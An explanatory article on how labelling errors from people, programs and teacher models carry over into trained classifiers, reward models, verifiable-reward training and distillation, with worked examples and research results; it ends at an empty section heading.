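# Training models on labels from humans and other models, and how labelling errors carry over

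## Labels, targets and models that learn from labels

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples that already have answers. The answer attached to an example is its label, and training adjusts the model until its output is close to the labels. People supply many of the labels, programs and other models supply the rest, and all three make mistakes.

A labeller is the person, program or model that supplies the labels. For example, a labeller might mark each of 1,000 answers to factual questions, such as when a town was founded, as right or wrong. A model then learns to predict the marks. The *target* is what the mark should record, in this case whether the answer is true. The *label* is the mark the labeller gave. The model's *prediction* is a guess at the label, but people often read it as a statement about the target.

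Suppose, with invented numbers, that the marks come out like this:

| | Marked right | Marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| False answers | 60 | 240 | 300 |

The labeller is correct on 900 answers out of 1,000. The 60 false answers marked right are false positives, and the 40 true answers marked wrong are false negatives. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes such errors with a formula from survey research, *Y* = *μ* + *ε*, where *Y* is the observed label, *μ* is the true label and *ε* is the error. Whoever trains the model sees only *Y*. With "right" coded as 1 and "wrong" as 0, *ε* is 0 for 900 of the answers, +1 for 60 and −1 for 40.

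The phrase "ground truth" can refer to either the target or the labels. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) use it for the true value, and point out that this value may be unknown or contested. Teams therefore use substitutes, often "gold labels" that experts write for a subset of the data or "silver labels" decided by majority vote. In everyday use, and in what follows, ground truth means labels that people treat as correct for training or testing, whether or not they match the target.

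Some of the reference answers in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test set of 4,326 short factual questions, were wrong, although they served as ground truth. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. When 1,218 questions were left, they compared the reference answers with the original sources and with the output of models that could search the web. They dropped 145 questions because the wording was ambiguous or the sources conflicted, corrected some others, and replaced single numbers with acceptable ranges. Over those steps, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4 percent with no change to the model.

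Even for plain facts, someone has to decide what counts as correct. One SimpleQA question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, but a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. Haas and colleagues ran an automatic grader ten times on each response, and its grades were among the least consistent for roughly correct numbers like this one.

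Emotions are harder to label than facts. For a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments, annotators tagged each comment with the emotions it conveyed, and the published labels kept any emotion that at least two annotators had chosen. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski describes a comment that five people read in five different ways. Its final label was "approval", which only two of the five had picked. A model trained on such labels matched them better than 87 percent of the annotators did, but the labels don't record what the comments' authors felt. Kucharski's reading is that the model had at best learned the rule for combining votes.

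### What fitting a model to labels means

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain the idea through logistic regression, a simple model that turns features of an example into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)))

For each of the 1,000 answers, *x*₁ might record whether it gives an exact date, and *x*₂ how many words it shares with an encyclopedia article. The weights *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the adjustable numbers, and *p* is the model's probability that the labeller marked the answer right. A large language model does something similar, with thousands of features that it computes for itself.

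Fitting means choosing the weights so that the model's probabilities agree with the labels as well as possible. The usual penalty for one answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's mark. If the labeller marked the answer "right" and the model gave "right" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.2, it is about 1.61. Training computes the penalty over many answers, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats. For a group of answers that the model does not distinguish, the penalty is smallest when the probability it gives to "right" equals the share that the labeller marked right.

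This calculation doesn't use the target. For one of the 60 false answers marked right, the penalty falls as the model grows more confident that the answer is right, just as it does for a true answer. Whether the model can learn to repeat the mistakes depends on whether they are random or systematic. Systematic mistakes follow some feature of the answers that a model could pick up.

### Why held-out labels miss the labeller's mistakes

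Developers normally test a model on examples that they kept out of training. They might train on 800 of the answers and hold out 200. This is a good way to detect a model that has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. It doesn't test the labeller's accuracy, because the same labeller marked the 200 held-out answers.

Suppose 20 of the 200 held-out marks are wrong, the same rate as before. A model that reproduces every mark, including the mistakes, scores 200 out of 200. A model that always predicts the truth scores 180, because its answer differs from the mark wherever the labeller was wrong. Measured against the target, the scores are reversed, so a developer who picks the model with the higher held-out score picks the worse one.

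If a model disagrees with the labels on a share *a* of the held-out answers, and the labels are wrong on a share *b*, the model's real error rate is between |*a* − *b*| and *a* + *b*. For example, if the held-out error is 5 percent and the labeller error is 10 percent, the real error is between 5 and 15 percent. The held-out test measures *a* but gives no information about *b*.

Collecting more labels from the same source does not help much. In a hypothetical example from Chew and colleagues, an annotator without medical knowledge labels a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures twice, and marks it false both times. Agreement between several annotators is not a safeguard in itself because, as Harvey and colleagues stress, they can all misread the concept in the same way.

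Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this point for an automatic checker that accepts or rejects a model's responses. They compare two situations in which the checker accepts exactly the same responses, but some of the accepted responses are wrong in the second situation and none are in the first. Everything that training can log (questions, responses, marks, the model's internal updates) has the same probability distribution in both, so an alarm that relies on the log alone would go off equally often in both. The theorem assumes that the log holds no information about correctness beyond the checker's marks. A reviewer who knows the subject brings in outside information, and is in effect another labeller.

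A model can score higher when its test questions come from the same annotators as its training data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this on OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 science questions written by 84 annotators. In each of five splits, the test questions came from a different group of five annotators who had written none of the training questions. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. Harder questions do not seem to explain the whole drop, because in a related test on single annotators, moving a small part of a new annotator's questions into the training set raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. On a much larger dataset with 380 annotators, the effect was slight. The annotators wrote the questions as well as the answers, so the drop reflects their habits of phrasing and not only wrong labels. A test set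 from the same people would have hidden the drop whatever its cause.

The remedy has to come from outside the labeller. In what Moya and colleagues call an audit, someone establishes the true label for a sample of the responses. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a method for fact-checking datasets in which four language models judge the examples and people then inspect the possible errors by hand. This takes far less work than checking every example by hand, but it can miss a mistake that the four models share with the original label.

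### People, programs and models as labellers

People can judge almost anything, so they label the tasks that nobody knows how to specify. But their habits and incentives affect what they produce. SimpleQA contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, which Haas and colleagues attribute to badly set incentives for the question writers.

A program labels answers by applying a fixed rule, such as comparing an answer with a stored solution, running code against tests, or looking up a fact in a database. It gives the same mark to the same answer each time. Its weakness is that the rule can differ from the target. If the database contains a wrong date, for example, the program will mark every correct answer that depends on that date as wrong.

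Models are now common labellers because they are cheap and can handle free text. Fang and colleagues caution that a language model produces the most likely continuation of its input, which may not be the correct label. A model that supplies labels for training another model is called the *teacher*, and the model trained on those labels is called the *student*.

Teacher models often also judge their students, which brings back the problem with held-out labels. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's responses to 10,000 instructions and another copy on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Both teachers then judged the two students on 805 new queries. Claude preferred its own student in 60.9 percent of comparisons, while GPT-4o preferred that same student in 49.3 percent. Both judges compared the same outputs, so the gap of almost 12 percentage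 points comes from the choice of judge. The experiment doesn't show which judge was more accurate, and the preferences may have had as much to do with style as with accuracy.

Many projects mix the three. In SimpleQA, people wrote the reference answers and a model compares new answers with them, so a wrong mark can come from a mistake in the reference answer or in the model's comparison.

### Three uses of a label

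The simplest use of the marks is to train a classifier, a model that outputs a mark. A classifier trained on the 1,000 marked answers could sort the next million into probably right and probably wrong. Medicine has many such classifiers. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure outcomes imperfectly, so algorithms can reproduce existing errors and even magnify them.

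Labels can also be used to train a *reward model*, which predicts human ratings. Its scores can then guide the training of another model. Each label is usually a person's choice between two answers. In the standard formula, given in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the model assigns each answer a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50 percent. If A's score is 2 points higher, it is about 88 percent. Fitting works as it did for the classifier, but uses people's choices instead of the marks.

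The third use skips the intermediate model. A model writes an answer, the labeller marks it, and the mark serves directly as a reward in that model's training. The model keeps producing new answers, which depend on what was rewarded before, so the labeller is no longer marking a fixed set of 1,000 answers.

The last two uses belong to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the answering model trains on the reward model's scores. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT and describes the reward signal as at best a proxy for the real objective.

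In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a *verifier* replaces the reward model. It checks each response and returns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The verifier is typically a program that compares the response with a known solution or runs the response's code against tests, but it can also be a model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under this name.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists factual questions among the tasks that suit a verifier, since a database lookup can check the answers, and says the method's main advantage is that it has no reward-model error. On this account, training can fail only when a response passes the check without being correct. That exception is large, because it includes all 60 of the false answers marked right in the table above. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives an example from programming: if a reward relies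 on tests to decide whether a program is correct, it will reward the verdict "correct" on every faulty program that the tests miss. So the first question is which labelling errors reach the trained model, and whether it matters who made them and how the training used the labels.

The other question is which parts of the process better labels would make unnecessary. Harvey and colleagues observe that if the true value were available for every item, nobody would need to annotate anything. The RLHF Book's *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling* makes the more modest claim that the reward model is optional for verifiable tasks, because a scoring function can be used instead. Yet Lambert also notes there that models trained with a lot of RLVR still use a lot of RLHF. If someone could reliably mark the 1,000 answers independently of the original labeller, it is not obvious whether a second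 model (a student, a reward model or a model that checks answers) would still be needed.

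## Random and systematic errors in labels

If a labeller gets 100 labels wrong out of 1,000, the errors might do a lot of harm to a model trained on them or almost none, depending on which answers were wrongly labelled.

Labelling errors are *random* if all examples with the same true label are equally likely to be mislabelled. A labeller whose finger slips on one answer in ten, whatever the answer, makes random errors. Errors are *systematic* if the chance of a wrong label also depends on other features of the example, which a learner can use to predict the errors. A labeller who believes anything confidently worded makes systematic errors.

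Researchers usually call labelling errors "noise" and divide them into more than two kinds. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) distinguishes three. In symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of flipping. In class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the true class, so false answers might be mislabelled more often than true ones, but all false answers are equally likely to be mislabelled. In instance-dependent noise, the chance varies between examples within a class. The first two kinds count as random error, and the third counts as systematic error.

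### The noise equation

Let *a* be the false-positive rate, the share of false answers that the labeller marks right. Let *b* be the false-negative rate, the share of true answers that the labeller marks wrong. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that an answer with features *x* is true. There are two ways for an answer to end up with the mark "right". It may be true and the labeller recognises it, which has probability (1 − *b*)*p*(*x*), or it may be false and the labeller lets it through, which has probability *a*(1 − *p*(*x*)). Adding the two gives

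P(label = 1 | *x*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) *p*(*x*)

A model fitted to the labels estimates the left-hand side, although its users want *p*(*x*). If *a* + *b* is less than 1, the left-hand side rises whenever *p*(*x*) does. Random errors therefore move the probabilities closer together but keep their order. With *a* = *b* = 0.1, for example, an answer that is certainly true gets 0.9 and one that is certainly false gets 0.1.

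A classifier normally outputs "right" when its probability is above 0.5. If the two error rates are equal and below one half, this decision stays the same, because *p*(*x*) = 0.5 gives *a* + (1 − 2*a*)/2 = 0.5 for any *a*. If both rates are exactly one half, every label is a coin toss. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* notes that no amount of computation helps then, and that a learner needs more examples as the rate approaches one half.

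Unequal rates move the threshold. Setting the left-hand side to 0.5 and solving for *p*(*x*) gives

*p*(*x*) = (0.5 − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

which is a lemma in the work of Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. If the labeller lets through 30 percent of false answers and never rejects a true one, then *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A model trained on these labels will accept an answer that has only a 30 percent chance of being true. The labeller in the earlier table, who passed 60 of 300 false answers and rejected 40 of 700 true ones, would move the threshold to about 0.40, assuming the errors were random. The shift only affects answers whose features leave real doubt. If the features settle whether an answer is true, *p*(*x*) is 0 or 1 and the decision is the same at either threshold.

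### The same 100 errors, placed differently

Suppose a labeller marks 1,000 answers, 700 true and 300 false, as "right" or "wrong", and mislabels 70 of the true answers and 30 of the false ones at random. Then 90 percent of the true answers and 10 percent of the false ones are labelled "right". If a model can tell true answers from false ones by their features, it fits the labels best by giving each true answer a 0.9 probability of being labelled "right" and each false answer a probability of 0.1. With a cutoff at 0.5, the model classifies all 1,000 answers correctly and disagrees only with the 100 wrong labels.

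This result depends on having enough data. A large network trained on only 1,000 answers could memorise every mark, including the slips. With more answers, each slip is outnumbered by correct marks on similar answers, so the model is less likely to memorise it.

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out how much data a learner needs when some labels are wrong. They assume a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and that each label flips independently with a probability *η* below one half. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule that is wrong on a share *d* of the examples disagrees with a share *η* + *d*(1 − 2*η*) of the labels on average, which is lowest for the correct rule. At *η* = 0.1, the correct rule disagrees with 10 percent of labels, and a rule that is wrong on 5 percent of examples disagrees with 14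 percent. At *η* = 0.45, the figures are 45 and 45.5 percent, so it takes far more examples to tell the two rules apart.

The learner can also use the lowest disagreement rate to estimate *η*, the labeller's error rate. This relies on the assumptions that the errors are random and that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. Without such assumptions, held-out labels give no information about the labeller's error rate, as noted earlier.

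Now suppose that the labeller makes no slips but believes any confidently worded answer. The labeller marks all 700 true answers "right", along with 100 false answers that are confidently worded, and marks the other 200 false answers "wrong". The labels now follow the simple rule that an answer is "right" if it is true or confidently worded. A model that learns this rule matches all 1,000 labels and is wrong only on the 100 confidently worded false answers.

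| | 100 random slips | 100 confident false answers marked right |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the truth | 900 | 900 |
| Model's outputs that match the labels | 900 | 1,000 |
| Model's outputs that match the truth | 1,000 | 900 |

When a labeller marks every confident false answer "right", more data from that labeller only makes the model more certain of that label. Suppose the model starts at a probability of 0.5 and updates by the counting rule (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) after *k* such answers. Its probability for "right" is then 0.92 after 10 answers, 0.99 after 100 and 0.999 after 1,000.

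The labels would also mislead anyone who used them for statistics. If 300 of the true answers were confidently worded as well, 75 percent of confident answers would be true, but the figure calculated from the labels would be 100 percent. Fang and colleagues warn social scientists that annotation errors can bias a later analysis even when the annotations look highly accurate.

### Networks trained on mostly wrong labels

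In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how much random label error a neural network can tolerate. They used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and added randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. In some experiments they added 20.

With ten digits, a random label is correct one time in ten. Of every 21 labels, one is deliberately correct and 20 are random, and about two of the random ones are also correct. That makes about 3 in 21 correct, or 14 percent. The other 18 are spread over nine wrong digits, so each wrong digit gets about 2 in 21, or 9.5 percent. Most of the labels are wrong, but the correct label is still the most common one for each digit.

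The networks could learn the correct label even when it was only slightly more common than each wrong one. With 100 random labels for each correct one, the correct digit has 10.9 percent of the labels and each wrong digit has 9.9 percent. A convolutional network (a type designed for images) trained on these labels still scored 91 percent on a correctly labelled test set, while a perceptron, the simplest network tested, fell to about 40 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a much deeper network stayed above 85 percent with ten random labels for each correct one.

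Rolnick and colleagues attribute this to the way training averages over batches of examples. Each label pushes the network's weights in some direction. Pushes from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel, while pushes from correct labels add up. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as they added noise. In practice, noisier labels require more data. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each (22,000 labels in total), and about 10,000 when there were fifty (510,000 in total).

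They also tried non-uniform noise, making some wrong digits more common than others while keeping 20 noisy labels per correct one. They favoured either the digits that networks most often confuse with the correct one, those least often confused with it, or random digits. Accuracy stayed close to the result for uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one. The choice of favoured digits made little difference, although random ones did slightly more harm than easily confused ones.

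These results show only that networks can tolerate random labelling errors. In all of these experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the image, so a scrawled 4 was no more likely than a neat one to be labelled 9. The correct label was still the most common one for every kind of image. The labeller who believes confident wording gets 90 percent of labels right, against 14 percent here, but does more lasting damage, because for one kind of answer a model is trained only on the wrong label. Rolnick and colleagues limit their claim to noise that no adversary has chosen, and they add that correct labels always work better than the same number of noisy ones.

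Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, found something similar with models as labellers. They deliberately trained teachers that were less than 30 percent accurate. Students trained on these teachers' soft labels, which spread probability over several classes instead of naming one, still reached 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to their theory, students can learn from such teachers when the correct class is usually among the teacher's top few choices and no particular wrong class regularly appears with it. If "cat" were among the top choices for every picture of a dog, a student could not learn to tell the two apart, even if the teacher always included "dog" too.

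### Errors that depend on difficulty

Labellers get hard examples wrong more often than easy ones, so many real errors are neither slips nor fixed prejudices. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one. Such errors are systematic, since a model can detect blur, but they don't always change what the model learns.

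If the features determine the true label, the best decision based on the labels is correct for every kind of example that the labeller gets right more than half the time, and wrong for every kind the labeller usually gets wrong. For example, a labeller who is right on 95 percent of clear X-rays and 60 percent of blurry ones can train a model that is right on both, given enough data. If the labeller is right on only 40 percent of the blurry ones, the model will learn the wrong diagnosis for them.

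A learner can pick the wrong rule even when the labeller is right more than half the time on average. Angluin and Laird give a small example in which 10 percent of items are of one kind and 90 percent of another, and the correct label for both kinds is "yes". The labeller is wrong on 60 percent of the rare kind and 48 percent of the common kind, so the correct rule, "yes" for everything, disagrees with 49.2 percent of the labels. A rule that labels the rare kind "no" and the common kind "yes" disagrees with only 47.2 percent, so a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements picks the wrong one.

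Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn this into a general theory. For a yes/no label, their measure of "relative signal strength" at an example is

(P(label = 1 | *x*) − ½) / (*p*(*x*) − ½)

with negative values counted as zero. If an answer is certainly true and the labeller marks such answers right 60 percent of the time, the signal strength is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the labeller marks them right 40 percent of the time, it is zero. Weak signals cost data, because the number of examples a learner needs grows as the signal shrinks. Where the signal is zero, more data doesn't help.

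Suppose the signal may be missing on a share *ε* of the examples. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any method that learns from the labels alone, there is some problem of this kind on which its error rate is at least *ε*/2 above the best achievable, however many labels it has. They also prove that a learner that ignores the noise has an error rate at most *ε* above the best achievable, apart from a term that shrinks with more data. In the example with confident answers, *ε* is 10 percent, so the two bounds are 5 and 10 percentage points. A learner could get down to 5 points by tossing a coin on every suspect answer, but it can't tell from the labels which answers are suspect.

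Islam and colleagues built a set of tests for labelling errors that occur because examples are hard to label. They took images with known labels, degraded them with effects such as blur, frost and noise, and had four different image classifiers label the degraded versions. For each image, they picked one of the four labels at random to use in training. Together with similar tests on handwritten digits and census records, this produced 90 settings in which the cause of the errors was known.

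The errors were often biased towards particular labels. On CIFAR-10, heavy visual noise pushed labels for many kinds of image towards "frog", and blur often pushed them towards "cat". Difficulty alone might scatter labellers' guesses and leave the correct label the most common, but a wrong guess that many labellers share can become more common than the correct one. Human labellers also tend to share wrong guesses.

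### What a correction has to know

Methods for correcting noisy labels differ mainly in what they assume about the errors. Angluin and Laird's method assumes only that every label flips independently at the same rate, below one half, and that the learner has a list of rules that includes the correct one. They contrast this with malicious errors, where an adversary may choose both the example and its label. They cite Kearns and Li's result that, for a wide range of problems, no learner can guarantee an error rate of 10 percent or less if the adversary controls 10 percent of the examples. Random flips at the same rate do not limit accuracy in this way.

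Natarajan and colleagues allow the false positive rate *a* and the false negative rate *b* to differ, but their theory assumes both are known. One of their corrections amounts to moving the cutoff on the model's predicted label probability from 0.5 to (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0, the new cutoff is 0.65, which is the probability that an answer with an even chance of being true is labelled true. They get the same effect in training by weighting mistakes on the two labels differently.

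Their other correction changes the penalty for each example. Write *L*(right) for the penalty the model would get if the correct label were "right", and *L*(wrong) for the penalty if it were "wrong". When the labeller's mark is "right", the corrected penalty is

[(1 − *a*) *L*(right) − *b* *L*(wrong)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

and the formula for "wrong" swaps *a* with *b* and the two penalties. The corrected penalties average out to what correct labels would have given. For example, take *a* = *b* = 0.1 and a true answer to which the model gives a 0.9 probability of "right". With a correct label, the penalty would be about 0.105. The corrected penalty is −0.17 if the mark is "right" and 2.58 if it is "wrong". Since a true answer gets those marks 90 and 10 percent of the time, the average is again 0.105. In one experiment on artificial data, the two methods achieved over 88 percent accuracy with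 40 percent of the labels corrupted.

The error rates are harder to estimate. If some answers are certainly true and others certainly false, the noise equation gives the rates, because the lowest label probability in the data is *a* and the highest is 1 − *b*. This method gives the wrong answer for the labeller who believes confident wording. The lowest probability is then 0 and the highest is 1, so both estimated error rates are zero and the correction leaves the labels unchanged.

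The method would fail even if we knew the true average rates. This labeller passes 100 of 300 false answers and rejects no true ones, so *a* is one third and *b* is 0. Inverting the noise equation gives the corrected probability that a confident false answer is true as (1 − ⅓)/(1 − ⅓), which is still 1. For the false answers that the labeller rejected, the same calculation gives −0.5. This impossible probability suggests that the errors are not random, but we can't tell from it which labels are wrong.

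Other methods look for individual labels that are likely to be wrong instead of estimating error rates. Co-Teaching trains two networks, and each picks the examples whose labels it fits most easily for the other to train on. DivideMix discards the labels its network fits poorly but keeps the images. Both methods rely on wrong labels being harder to fit than correct ones, which is plausible for random errors because they follow no pattern. But a systematic error can be the easiest pattern in the dataset to learn. For example, if labellers favour confidently worded answers, a model can learn to recognise confident wording more easily than truth.

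Islam and colleagues tested Co-Teaching and DivideMix on CIFAR-10, comparing their difficulty-based noise with an older benchmark in which imperfect classifiers label clean images. When about 19 percent of labels were wrong, the type of noise made little difference. Plain training reached 79.1 percent accuracy on the older benchmark and 78.9 percent on images labelled under simulated snow, while Co-Teaching reached 82.3 and 84.3 percent. DivideMix did worse than plain training on both, at 68.8 and 67.6 percent. In other settings, however, they report that Co-Teaching and DivideMix failed in ways they did not on the older benchmark at comparable noise rates. They attribute this to the direction of the errors and the resulting class imbalance. Errors in the older benchmark also depend on the example, so the experiment compares two kinds of systematic error. A developer who knows the error rate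 and knows that the errors depend on the example still can't be sure that a correction will work.

Sometimes leaving label errors uncorrected works best. Zhu and colleagues took a network that had learned image features without labels and fitted a linear classifier on top, making no correction for the noise. At the time, this gave the best results on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR images with noisy labels. One likely reason is that features learned without labels can't be affected by the labeller's mistakes, and a linear classifier has little capacity to memorise them.

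None of these methods can work from the data alone once the error rates can vary freely between examples. The noise equation then has *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) in place of *a* and *b*. Each kind of example has three unknowns, these two error rates and the share of answers that are actually right, but the data supply only one number, the share labelled "right". If that share is 90 percent for some group of answers, it could be that 90 percent are right and the labeller made no mistakes, or that all of them are wrong and the labeller marked 90 percent as "right". As with the automatic checker that Moya and colleagues studied, more data from the same source can't distinguish these cases, so a correction has to assume which one holds.

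The theory therefore suggests getting labels from another source. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves a lower bound on error that grows in proportion to the noise, and takes this as some justification for using clean samples. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) use a small set of trusted labels to correct for noise, aiming to handle even noise so bad that a classifier confidently predicts the wrong label. In the example with confident answers, a random sample of 100 answers with trusted labels would include about ten false answers that the labeller had approved. All ten would be confidently worded, which is enough to suggest where the labeller goes wrong. But if the developer used the sample only to estimate the overall error rate, the estimate would be 10 percent, the same as for the labeller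 who makes random slips.

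## How a strong model labels data for a weaker one

Correctly labelled examples are much scarcer than unlabelled ones, so developers often have a large model label the rest and then train a smaller model on them. Researchers call this *distillation* and refer to the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer has 1,000 factual answers with trusted marks and a million more without marks. The developer starts by choosing which of the million to label. The chosen answers should resemble those the student will be given in use, and someone should be able to check at least some of the labels. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team chose questions for a set of worked solutions in mathematics, coding and science. The team used a language model to screen the questions, and dropped those whose answers were hard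 to verify and those the model could answer without step-by-step reasoning.

Next, the teacher labels the chosen examples. The developer can first train the teacher on the 1,000 trusted marks, or put a few of them in its instructions. *SLaM* (Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2023) points out that this step is expensive and usually happens only once. Whoever trains the student may have the teacher's labels but be unable to get more.

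The developer then filters out labels that look unreliable. For the Qwen dataset, the model QwQ-32B wrote several solutions to each question. The team removed solutions with a wrong final answer, a lot of repetition, obvious guesswork or a mixture of languages, among other faults. If QwQ-32B kept failing on a question, human annotators judged its responses. Checking final answers requires reference answers or test cases, so the process also relies on labels from another source. A solution that reaches the right answer through a bad argument can still pass these checks.

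The student trains as described earlier, but on the teacher's labels instead of a person's. As with any labeller, the test labels should come from another source. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to keep the trusted labels out of both training and the teacher's instructions, and to decide in advance how much agreement is enough. Otherwise they may keep rewording the instructions until the teacher happens to fit the test set.

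*Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a teacher model can be chosen and tested. The team wanted to label whether a patient's condition had improved, stayed the same or worsened since the last scan. They compared five models on 500 manually annotated reports, chose Qwen2.5-32B, and had it label another 95,169. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a labeller finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The new method scored 94.0 percent for spotting sentences that compare two scans and 83.8 percent for labelling the change, compared with 82.7 and 78.5 percent for older annotation methods. The models did less well on "worsened", the category a doctor would least want to miss. Wang and colleagues also stress that the labels record what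 the radiologist wrote, which may leave out minor or stable problems.

### Hard labels, soft labels and written answers

A *hard label* names one class, while a *soft label* gives the teacher's probability for every class. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier is very unlikely to mistake it for a garbage truck and far less likely to mistake it for a carrot, but the hard label "car" omits this difference in probability.

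A network computes a score *z* for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is the *temperature*, normally 1. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together. With invented scores of 10, 4 and 0, the teacher's label for the BMW looks like this:

| Class | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 5 |
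|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | 0.9975 | 0.70 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.21 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

At a temperature of 1, the soft label has almost the same effect as the hard one, because the two unlikely classes add almost nothing to the student's penalty. At 5, the student also has to match the teacher in giving a truck a higher probability than a carrot. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher's labels, then returns to 1 after training. If the developer also has correct labels, the student can train on both. Raising the temperature shrinks the adjustments from soft labels by a factor of about *T*², so Hinton and colleagues multiply that part of the penalty by *T*² to keep the balance between the two kinds of label.

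"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" compares networks on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained on hard labels made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

Another experiment removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student at first missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because a single number in the network, its bias toward answering "3", was much too low. Raising that number reduced the misses to 14. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits, such as a 2 that looked somewhat like a 3.

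Language models can use written answers as labels. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of tens of thousands. A worked solution of 500 tokens therefore gives the student 500 hard labels. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can instead train on them as soft labels, one at each position.

Either model can write the training text. In *off-policy* distillation, the teacher writes it and the student learns to predict each next token as the teacher did. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes it and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every point. The student then gets labels for situations that its own mistakes led to, which might never appear in the teacher's text.

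The usual penalty for soft labels is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ), which is zero when the two models' probabilities agree. When they differ, the penalty depends on which model's probabilities are used as *p*. Suppose the teacher divides its probability equally between two wordings, while the student gives one of them 99 percent. The penalty is 1.61 with the teacher's probabilities as *p* and 0.64 with the student's. The second version, called the "reverse" divergence, penalizes a student less for settling on one good wording.

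### Reasons to train the smaller model

Developers deploy a weaker student instead of the better teacher mainly because the student takes less computation to run. The teacher labels each training example once, but a deployed model runs for every user. Hinton and colleagues note that training can take a huge amount of computation and doesn't need to happen in real time, while a service with many users has strict limits on delay and computing resources.

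In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek says it released small versions of its reasoning model to widen access and reduce energy use. The full model has 671 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, which would take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers ran small versions with 8 to 70 billion parameters on one PC with a 48-gigabyte graphics card, but used the full model through DeepSeek's online service.

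Running a model locally also helps with privacy. For example, a hospital could process patient records without sending them to another company. Even smaller models can run on a phone or laptop without a connection. Qwen3 includes models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters.

Distillation also reduces the computing needed to train a small model. The largest Qwen3 models go through four stages of training after learning from general text. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, distilling the smaller models took a tenth of the computing time those stages would have needed and gave better results.

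### How DeepSeek and Qwen train their small models

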